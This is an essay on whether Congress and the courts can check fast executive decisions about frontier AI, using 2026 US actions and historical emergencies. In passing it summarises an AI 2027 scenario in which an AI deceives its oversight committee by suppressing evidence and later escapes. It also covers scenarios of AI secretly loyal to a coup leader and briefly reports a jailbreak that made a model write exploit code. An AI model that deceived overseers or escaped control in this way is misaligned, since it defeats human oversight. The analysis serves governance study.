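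The difficulty of prediction is a stronger argument against regulation than the slowness of regulators, because a faster regulator still wouldn't know what rules to write. But this argument applies mostly to technical rules, not to value judgments such as how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to lose a race. The need for a chain of command also doesn't show that legislators should have no say in its orders.

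Aschenbrenner does expect Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and thinks it will have to be involved to provide checks and balances. In a footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. Congress would therefore help decide whether the project exists and who runs it, but he doesn't explain how it would influence the project's weekly decisions. He admits that almost nobody has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

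The evidence up to December 2026 supports only part of the forecast, whose deadline hasn't passed. National security concerns did draw the government in quickly. Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, which pushed the administration into an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the president signed an order in June creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models, and that senior officials had reportedly discussed taking government stakes in AI companies.

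However, a gatekeeper decides who may use a finished model, while the head of a government project would decide what to train. The leading companies haven't merged, and Congress hasn't appropriated trillions for them. The best available figure for how many people were making the government's decisions is an impression from Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom OpenAI had just hired. He said that roughly 15 people were improvising AI policy, according to *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Ball was criticizing officials whose decisions would affect his new employer.

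### The committee in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee decides whether to keep using a suspect AI system. It votes 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending and 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending, where humans lose control, so the outcome depends on two members' votes.

In the slowdown ending, the president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five leading competitors' projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The committee grows to 5–10 technology executives and 5–10 officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. During the 2028 election campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress "would be much too slow", and most voters accept this.

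The election is mostly fair, but only because enough committee members vote to keep it that way. The forecasters think the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use AI to end democracy, and find both outcomes plausible. Congress has its best chance if the committee splits, because then the AI systems wouldn't all be working for one side.

Another danger is that a deceptive AI has to persuade only the ten people making the decision. In the race ending, Agent-5, the next AI system, works out what evidence would make the committee stop and prevents that evidence from appearing.

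The forecasters drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so the committee reflects more than one writer's ideas. But players in an exercise don't face real voters or lawsuits, so they may have found it easier to leave Congress out than real officials would.

### How AI could strengthen the shift

Presidents have usually had more formal authority than practical control. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Nearly three million people work in the executive branch, and they can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist it.

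Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four expand what a president can do: more frequent emergencies, automated law enforcement, mass propaganda and secret military systems. The fifth would give the president control over the executive branch itself. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every government memo agrees with the president's views. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely, but the model could apply the president's presumed preferences to all the others. He cites an early example from 2025, when the administration used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email.

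Replacing human staff with AI could also remove a check on illegal orders. As O'Keefe (2026) explains in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, soldiers and civil servants have strong reasons to refuse such orders because they have their own values, owe a duty to the Constitution, and lack many of the legal protections a president has. An AI system built only to obey wouldn't fear prosecution or worry about its reputation. It could also do far more damage than one corrupt employee, because a single system might eventually do the work of a whole department. O'Keefe proposes that Congress approve such systems before the government uses them in sensitive areas.

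Human staff also matter when time is short because they can warn outsiders. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo. By then, the government had required security clearances at OpenBrain, and the company had sidelined or fired employees sympathetic to AI safety for fear of leaks. If obedient AI systems had replaced the remaining researchers, nobody might have been left to leak the memo.

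Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Forethought argues that a small group could do without them if AI systems working as staff were openly loyal to a leader, if someone had built secret loyalties into AI systems, or if only a few people could use the most capable systems. It expects less scrutiny during a crisis. In one of its illustrations, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

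These arguments depend on how governments build and use AI. Forethought assumes systems much more capable than those of 2025, and it expects pressure on developers to make government AI follow the law. In 2026, Rozenshtein and O'Keefe acknowledged in LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" how the executive branch works. The loss of human subordinates is therefore a risk for later in a takeoff, whereas secrecy and old statutes already matter.

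### A timing test for accountability

A simple test shows whether accountability can still change the outcome after an official has acted. Counting from the day of the decision, let *N* be the time until people who could object notice it, *D* the time they need to debate it, *E* the time they need to enforce a remedy, and *L* the time until lock-in. Accountability can change the outcome only if

*N* + *D* + *E* < *L*.

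The table applies the test to the two choices about the training run. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Days | Halting the run (reversible) | Continuing the run (irreversible if the system escapes) |
|---|---|---|
| To notice the decision | 30 | 30 |
| To debate it | 40 | 40 |
| To enforce a remedy | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |
| To lock-in | 365, when a rival would overtake | 20, when the system would escape |
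| Result | Passes with 285 days to spare | Fails by 60 days |

Faster debate wouldn't be enough in the second case. Even if legislators agreed immediately, noticing the decision and enforcing a remedy would take 40 days, twice as long as they have. If they learned of the decision on the first day, they would still have less than 10 days to debate it. If nobody could notice the problem until the system had escaped, no process that started after the decision could pass the test.

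The reversible decision isn't always safe either. If the rival were only 60 days behind, legislators would need 20 days more than they had. Telling them on the first day would cut the time needed from 80 days to 50, which would be enough. That would save as much time as cutting the debate from 40 days to 10.

The pressures described above affect different parts of the test. Secrecy and limited access to models increase *N*, legislators' reluctance increases *D*, and broad statutes and deferential courts increase *E*. Faster AI progress reduces *L*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, has proposed that AI companies be transparent about "everything but the model weights". That transparency would reduce *N*.

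The test depends on *L*, which nobody knows in advance, so officials and legislators could disagree about whether there is time to debate. The test also leaves out deterrence. An official who expects to lose office or go to prison may decide more carefully even when nobody can reverse the decision. Deterrence works only if voters and courts can still punish that official later, and the committee in *AI 2027* could have prevented them from doing so.

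### Objections

Power might move to company leaders instead of officials. Companies already make some of the most important decisions. Axios reported that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic chose to hold back its Mythos Preview model and OpenAI chose to release a cybersecurity model in tiers. Stix and colleagues warn that companies could use internal AI to accumulate power without outsiders noticing. Forethought thinks company executives are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems.

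This objection changes the prediction about who would decide, but it doesn't give the public more say. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and Aschenbrenner uses this to argue for a government project. But Forethought considers coups much more likely if there is only one leading project. Several competing companies would at least make it harder for one small group to control all the strongest systems. Company executives and government officials could also share power, as they do on the committee in *AI 2027*.

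Another objection is that executives are slow and divided too. The Manhattan Project was slow to start. Albert Einstein wrote to the president about atomic weapons in 1939, but the government didn't begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. Aschenbrenner describes how the responsible committee ignored a British report for months, and he expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI. In 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had to ask the administration which agencies were making its decisions about AI models (Fortune, 2026).

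A slow executive doesn't necessarily help Congress, though. Officials who recognize a problem late have less time to consult anyone, and they can be slow and still decide before Congress does. Division within the executive helps Congress more, because officials who lose an internal argument have a reason to tell legislators about it.

The strongest objection is that if a government project costs trillions of dollars, Congress has to fund it and can attach conditions. O'Keefe points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defense purchases. According to 24/7 Wall St., the Defense Department's 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems, so legislators have a chance to set conditions now.

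Congress would lose much of this leverage if private investors paid for the project. Congress can also fund a project without most of its members knowing about it, as it did with the Manhattan Project. If a project faced a large decision every three weeks, it would face about seventeen of them between annual spending bills. Congress could still cut off the money between bills, but a project that had already bought its chips could keep running for some time. Congress has the most leverage before the project starts, when officials still need the money and legislators can demand reports and limits in return.

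## What happened when Washington acted quickly on frontier AI in 2026?

Events in 2026 partly tested these arguments. Congress had passed no law on when a company may release a frontier model, and the government had no project to build one. But in the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, executive officials took five steps that affected which models people could use and what research companies could do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, was involved in several of them.

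| Step | Who decided | Legal authority | How long it took | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on frontier models, June 2 | The president | The Constitution and laws in general, no particular statute | About two months after Mythos | Technology leaders before the signing, the public after it |
| Directive that took two Anthropic models offline, June 12 | The commerce secretary | Export-control law | Under 90 minutes to comply, 18 days in force | Anthropic, which announced it the same day |
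| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | Unnamed officials asked and OpenAI agreed | None, because it was a request | 12 days until clearance | The public, from OpenAI's announcement |
| Framework for testing models, early August | Several agencies | The June order | 60 days allowed | Outsiders knew it existed but not its contents |
| Request to pause cryptography research, reported in December | The NSA | None, because it was a request | Months of private talks | Officials and the companies |

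### The June order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, the section containing these provisions does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

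The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony for a stricter version of the order but canceled it hours beforehand, Tillipman (2026) recounts in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. The cancellation reportedly followed pressure in phone calls from David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. Rozenshtein and another legal scholar, Kevin Frazier, called it "governance by phone call". Twelve days after the cancellation, the president signed a version that cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer window would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

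Some deliberation therefore took place and changed the policy, but only people who could reach the president took part. Congress has no formal role in drafting an executive order and could have overridden this one only by statute. Its control of spending gave it little leverage, because the order relies on money that Congress had already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported to legislators in July that it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work, and that the order didn't define a covered frontier model.

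The order also moved the key decision to a more secretive agency. Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested frontier models under publicly announced agreements with their developers and reported more than 40 assessments. CAISI kept testing models, but Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a week after the signing, officials told it to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

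### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, in any country, including the company's own employees. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

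Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company later learned that the concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit.

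Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an unnamed official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defenses. If so, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the lockdown. Gizmodo reports that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity, so it can't settle the matter.

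Lutnick's legal authority came from export-control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a license for a particular export. These letters take effect without the usual public comment period. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in Lutnick's letter. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

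The harder legal question is whether using a chatbot exports anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival might copy Fable's abilities by training its own model on millions of Fable's answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein was less dismissive, writing in Lawfare that the order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework".

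Outsiders reacted quickly. Bloomberg published the letter on the fourth day. On the sixth, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had followed the statute's public-notice process, and who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. They wanted a reply by June 26 and offered a classified discussion. On the eleventh day, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

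The executive branch ended the dispute itself. On June 26 it let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) records that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and to provide computing power for testing and research.

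On the timing test, people noticed this decision in less than a day because the affected company announced it. Enforcing a remedy would have taken longer. The lawsuit was a week old when Lutnick withdrew the controls, and the withdrawal gave the court less reason to decide whether access to a model is an export. Another commerce secretary may therefore be able to use the same theory without a ruling against it. The directive was easy to reverse, so even a slow review could have restored access to the models, though it could not have made up for the lost weeks.

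### From a request to a secret framework

Two weeks after the Fable directive, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, quotes OpenAI as saying it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on social media as "Bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

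OpenAI had agreed to a request to wait. No official had ordered it to, so a court had no order to strike down. A customer might have lost twelve days of access because of that agreement. Legislators could ask who had made the request and why, but they had no formal decision to examine.

Tillipman, who studies government purchasing, explains that companies might agree to optional requests because they want government contracts. All the leading developers sell to the government or want to, and they had seen what happened when Anthropic argued with the Defense Department over a contract. An agency can favor companies that take part in the voluntary framework when it awards contracts, and can later require participation. A presidential memorandum issued days after the June order directed defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly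 conflicts with its AI policies. The order's disclaimer doesn't prevent any of this, because choosing suppliers isn't licensing.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the order's deadline, and then declined to publish it. In November, three months after Senator Warner wrote to ask for the standards, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

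Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because, as Tillipman accepts, developers who knew them would train their models to pass. But she sees no similar case for hiding the standard or for leaving companies with no meaningful way to challenge a designation. As a hypothetical example of what such secrecy could conceal, the Center for American Progress describes officials naming one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other party's. It offers no evidence that this has happened.

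In September the dispute turned to whether the country needed a law at all. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills the House votes on, was reluctant to legislate. A voluntary accord followed on September 29. It depends on its participants' continued consent, whereas a statute would bind companies and the president whether or not they agreed. If the president is the only guardrail, the main check on his decisions is the next presidential election, in which Trump can't run.

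### The cryptography request

The fifth step came closest to the hypothetical decision about halting a training run, because it concerned research. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

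The private discussions had begun much earlier, in the summer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On LessWrong, interstice (2026) reposted the article and thought its most interesting detail was that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

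Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration issued its own statement the same day, after a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

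The case for secrecy was stronger here than in June, since announcing that a cipher has a weakness tells attackers where to look. But officials could have kept the finding from the public and still told the intelligence committees, in a classified briefing, that they were asking companies to stop a line of research. The public learned of the Fable directive within hours but of the cryptography talks only after months, because people notice when a popular product is switched off, while nobody outside a laboratory can see that it has stopped an experiment. Like the NSA, a government that halted a secret training run could keep its decision from the public.

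### Licensing, emergency or burden

The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, without explicit authority from Congress. Transformer reached a similar conclusion within days of the Fable directive. It called the directive "the worst version" of licensing because officials had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

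Transformer and Anthropic both object to who decides and by what rules, not to the government having the power to stop a dangerous model. Transformer thinks some form of licensing may be necessary, and Anthropic said, even as it protested, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. GPT-5.6 supports their reading better than Fable 5 does, because OpenAI waited for approval even though no directive had forbidden the release. If the NSA has since turned back other models, as the December reports suggest, the practice continued after the summer.

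On another reading, officials responded reasonably to an emergency. Fable 5 was already in public use, so any delay would have given an attacker more time with it. Only its safeguards kept ordinary users from Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. The unnamed official had suggested that the danger could pass within a few weeks, and the controls ended after eighteen days.

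However, the public evidence for an emergency is thin. Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported jailbreak exposed nothing special, although the company was defending its own product. It had some independent support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, who asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government may have had a more serious concern that it kept secret, but nobody outside the government could confirm that.

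A third group of critics worries mainly about harm to American companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays a Politico report that some in the industry had begun to miss the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

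The measurable delays were short, at 18 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6. At the pace METR measured, the best models' time horizon grows by about 12% in 18 days. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily delay research, though Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the new models along with everyone else. Uncertainty probably hurts companies more than the delays do, because they can't plan a release around a threshold they haven't seen. A published standard would address much of both this complaint and the one about secret licensing.

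### What the courts and Congress did

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the best evidence against the claim that accountability fails when decisions are made quickly. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept.

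Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline the president told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, a federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction suspending all three measures while the case continued. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

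The court acted 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the president's post, and it protected the company from most of the harm it feared. In August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) made the ruling final on most of Anthropic's claims. The court found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. A short hearing might have changed the outcome. The department mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation, and the company could easily have shown that it has no access to them once the department installs them.

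But the department had also used a second statute, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under that statute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the court's reluctance to manage the department's access to AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude posed a security risk.

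Anthropic therefore escaped the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Defense Department kept its own exclusion. The case shows that a court can check a president within a month, even when he cites national security, but only under favorable conditions. The president announced the ban on social media, so it was public from the start. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and pointed to possible losses of billions of dollars. The measures were also reversible, whereas the continued training run in the earlier example became irreversible after 20 days, a week less than this court took to act. Nobody was in Anthropic's position when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and a company would struggle to challenge a framework it couldn't read.

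Legislators had little effect on these five decisions. The House members' letter and the senators' letter in August put useful questions on the record, but the recipients didn't have to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only if the majority party wants one. Some states had passed their own laws on frontier developers. Members of Congress introduced bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act and proposals for government approval before release, but none of the major federal proposals had become law by early December.

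### Speed or political choice

The need for speed explains the first few hours of the Fable directive best. If officials believed that a model already in public use could help attackers break into government systems, they couldn't wait weeks for public comments, let alone for a statute. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the letter omitted the reason. Officials could have written a sentence about cybersecurity in a minute and sent any secret details separately. Before June 9, they had also asked Anthropic to delay the release, so they'd had at least a few days to prepare an explanation.

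For most of the other decisions, officials had time to consult more widely or explain themselves. The president put off signing his own order for twelve days after technology leaders objected, which suggests that he could have used that time to consult Congress. Agencies had finished the framework by August, and publishing its main standards would have taken very little time. The NSA and the companies discussed cryptography for months.

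In the Defense Department dispute, a San Francisco court found no urgent need to skip advance notice. Officials can do so when a delay would defeat the purpose of their action, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government froze it. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years, Hegseth had chosen the three-day deadline himself, and the department kept negotiating with the company until March 4, a day after calling it a security risk.

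Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also supports the political explanation, but on different grounds. It describes the June order as a continuation of how the administration already governed, with broad executive discretion. If so, slower AI progress would have changed when officials made these decisions more than how they made them.

The two explanations partly overlap, though. A president who prefers to act alone can do so more easily when the technology keeps producing plausible emergencies, and the Center for American Progress's concession suggests that a more cautious president might also have used export controls in June. Speed also explains Congress's failure to pass a statute better than it explains the secrecy. Only about eight months passed between the Mythos announcement and early December. California took twelve months to bring SB 53 into force, so a Congress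 that started in April and worked at the same pace would still have needed four more months.

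## How did legislatures act in earlier emergencies?

Congress can move much faster than California did. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury Department sent over a draft, and in 2020 it passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion in eight days. In both years, every member knew there was an emergency. During the Second World War, by contrast, Congress funded the atomic bomb when almost none of its members knew what the money was for.

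Legislators may therefore not know that there is a decision to make, or they may know but not have time to debate it. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other. Faster voting, for example, wouldn't have helped a member of Congress in 1944 who had never heard of the atomic bomb.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

At first, the Manhattan Project spent money that Congress had granted for other purposes, mainly funds for the Army's engineers and a budget line called "Expediting Production". By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. They couldn't get that much without Congress, so President Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

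On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin on the Manhattan Project in Rayburn's office. They described the project's cost and science, the bomb's likely power and its place in the war strategy. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed the Senate's two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior members of its military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson recounts that officials telephoned one of the four senators an hour beforehand to invite him and told him not to tell his staff where he was going.

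The seven agreed to help hide the money from everyone else. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes General Leslie Groves, the project's director, on how this worked in the House. Officials would tell Rayburn in advance where the requests would appear in the bill, and the three leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question the requests. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had asked about the money. Senator Millard Tydings later recalled that Marshall asked the Senate committee for a billion dollars without saying what it was for, and that the committee asked whether a billion would be enough.

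Manhattan Project leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress as well as from Germany. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that they feared legislators could stop the project by cutting its funds or forcing a public debate, whereas Germany probably couldn't stop it merely by learning of it. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war production began asking about a plant in Washington State. Truman dropped the inquiry at the request of Secretary of War Henry Stimson, and officials briefed him fully only after he became president.

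Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent. He had heard that scientists were "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product could keep Berlin burning for a year. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation unless the War Department told him more. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how the department handled him. Two weeks earlier, officials had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far but declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee hadn't objected. Patterson, Stimson's deputy, told Engel and two colleagues that he didn't know the nature of the project himself. Much of the conversation was about land, housing and roads. Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, which he thought would satisfy him for the time being.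 In May, Engel and four other appropriators spent two days touring the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and returned ready to support the next budget.

Engel could therefore ask whether the Army was paying too much for houses, but not whether the country should build the weapon or how to use it. Rayburn and his colleagues knew enough to ask those questions, but they pledged their support at the same meeting where they learned of the bomb. They had no staff or experts to consult and couldn't discuss the bomb with other members. Almost eighteen months passed between the briefing in Rayburn's office and the bombing of Hiroshima, so lack of time didn't prevent them from deliberating.

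Briefing twenty legislators instead of seven, and giving them a few cleared advisers, would have added little risk, because the project's secrets were already getting out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed much of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so Soviet intelligence knew more about the weapon than almost anyone in Congress. Investigators also handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, most of them careless, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Secrecy still had value, since neither Germany nor Japan seems to have learned what the project was doing, and telling more than 500 legislators would have made a leak more likely.

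### Ten minutes to decide on nuclear war

Congress has no part in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither it nor the military can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If sensors detected an attack, the president would join an emergency call with military leaders, hear the options, choose one (probably from a book of prepared plans) and confirm their identity with a personal code. The military would then prepare the launch.

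Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines perhaps half that. Some of that time would go to detecting the attack and transmitting orders, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "not designed to debate the decision."

No legislature could hold a useful debate in ten minutes, but the president's authority over nuclear weapons also covers decisions that could wait much longer. A president doesn't need anyone's consent to order the first nuclear strike of a war, even with no missiles in the air. Some members of Congress accept that a president under attack can't consult them, but have introduced bills to give Congress a say over first use. Whether Congress has the constitutional power to impose such a limit is unsettled.

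Presidents gained sole authority to order a nuclear strike before they faced a short deadline for using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the policy to a 1948 National Security Council paper. No other country had an atomic bomb then, and an American one would have taken hours to reach its target by plane. Missiles that could cross the Arctic in half an hour came about a decade later and gave presidents a new reason to keep the authority. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2024. In a recent poll, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with it. The instruction that sets out the authority isn't public (The Republic of Agora, 2025).

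In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Garamendi (2026) argues that Congress has had almost eighty years to debate what nuclear weapons are for but has recently left most of that question to the military. Garamendi, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, acknowledges that Congress legislates in detail, for example by requiring the country to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles. But he complains that it held no hearings on the Sentinel missile program even when the program was badly delayed and over budget, and that it rarely questions the assumptions behind nuclear strategy.

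Garamendi, a critic of nuclear spending, may be mistaking agreement with the military for deference to it. Pry also gives a more favorable account of the years after 1945, when Congress often dominated nuclear policy and created most of the agencies that still carry it out. Those years suggest that legislators can regain influence over a secret technology once they know about it, although Congress never regained a part in the launch decision.

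An AI project could follow the same pattern. A law might let the president act alone when a model is about to escape. The deadline would be real, but later presidents could also use the law for slower decisions unless it explicitly excluded them.

### Two laws in two weeks

Congress had days rather than minutes to act in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Each column of the table starts on the day the first draft of the legislation appeared.

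| Day | Bank rescue, 2008 | Pandemic relief, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | September 20: the Treasury sends its draft | March 19: the Senate majority leader introduces his bill |
| 2 | Senate Democrats publish a rival plan | Senators negotiate |
| 3 | Senators question the Treasury secretary in public | Democrats block the bill, 47–47 |
| 4 | House members question him | Democrats block it again, 49–46 |
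| 6 | Talks continue | Leaders reach a deal, and the Senate passes it 96–0 |
| 8 | Negotiators agree on a bill | The House passes it by voice vote, and the president signs |
| 9 | The House rejects it, 228–205 | |
| 11 | The Senate passes a longer version, 74–25 | |
| 13 | The House passes it, 263–171, and the president signs | |

The Treasury's draft of the 2008 bailout bill was two and a half pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. It would have let the Treasury secretary spend up to $700 billion on mortgage assets that banks couldn't sell. Section 8 would have barred courts and agencies from reviewing the secretary's decisions (Treasury Department, 2008).

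The Bush administration's 2008 financial rescue proposal did not let courts review the government's purchases of troubled assets, and legislators changed this first. JURIST's *Senate Democrats fault lack of judicial review in Bush financial rescue proposal* (2008) covered a plan from Senator Christopher Dodd that would have allowed such review. Negotiators also added a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, and divided the money into installments so that Congress could try to block the last $350 billion.

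Ordinary members had much less influence than the negotiators. House leaders allowed no amendments to the bill. Republicans asked for an open debate, then for a single Republican amendment, and lost both times by voice vote, according to *Providing for the consideration of the Senate amendment to H.R. 3997* (House Rules Committee Republicans, 2008).

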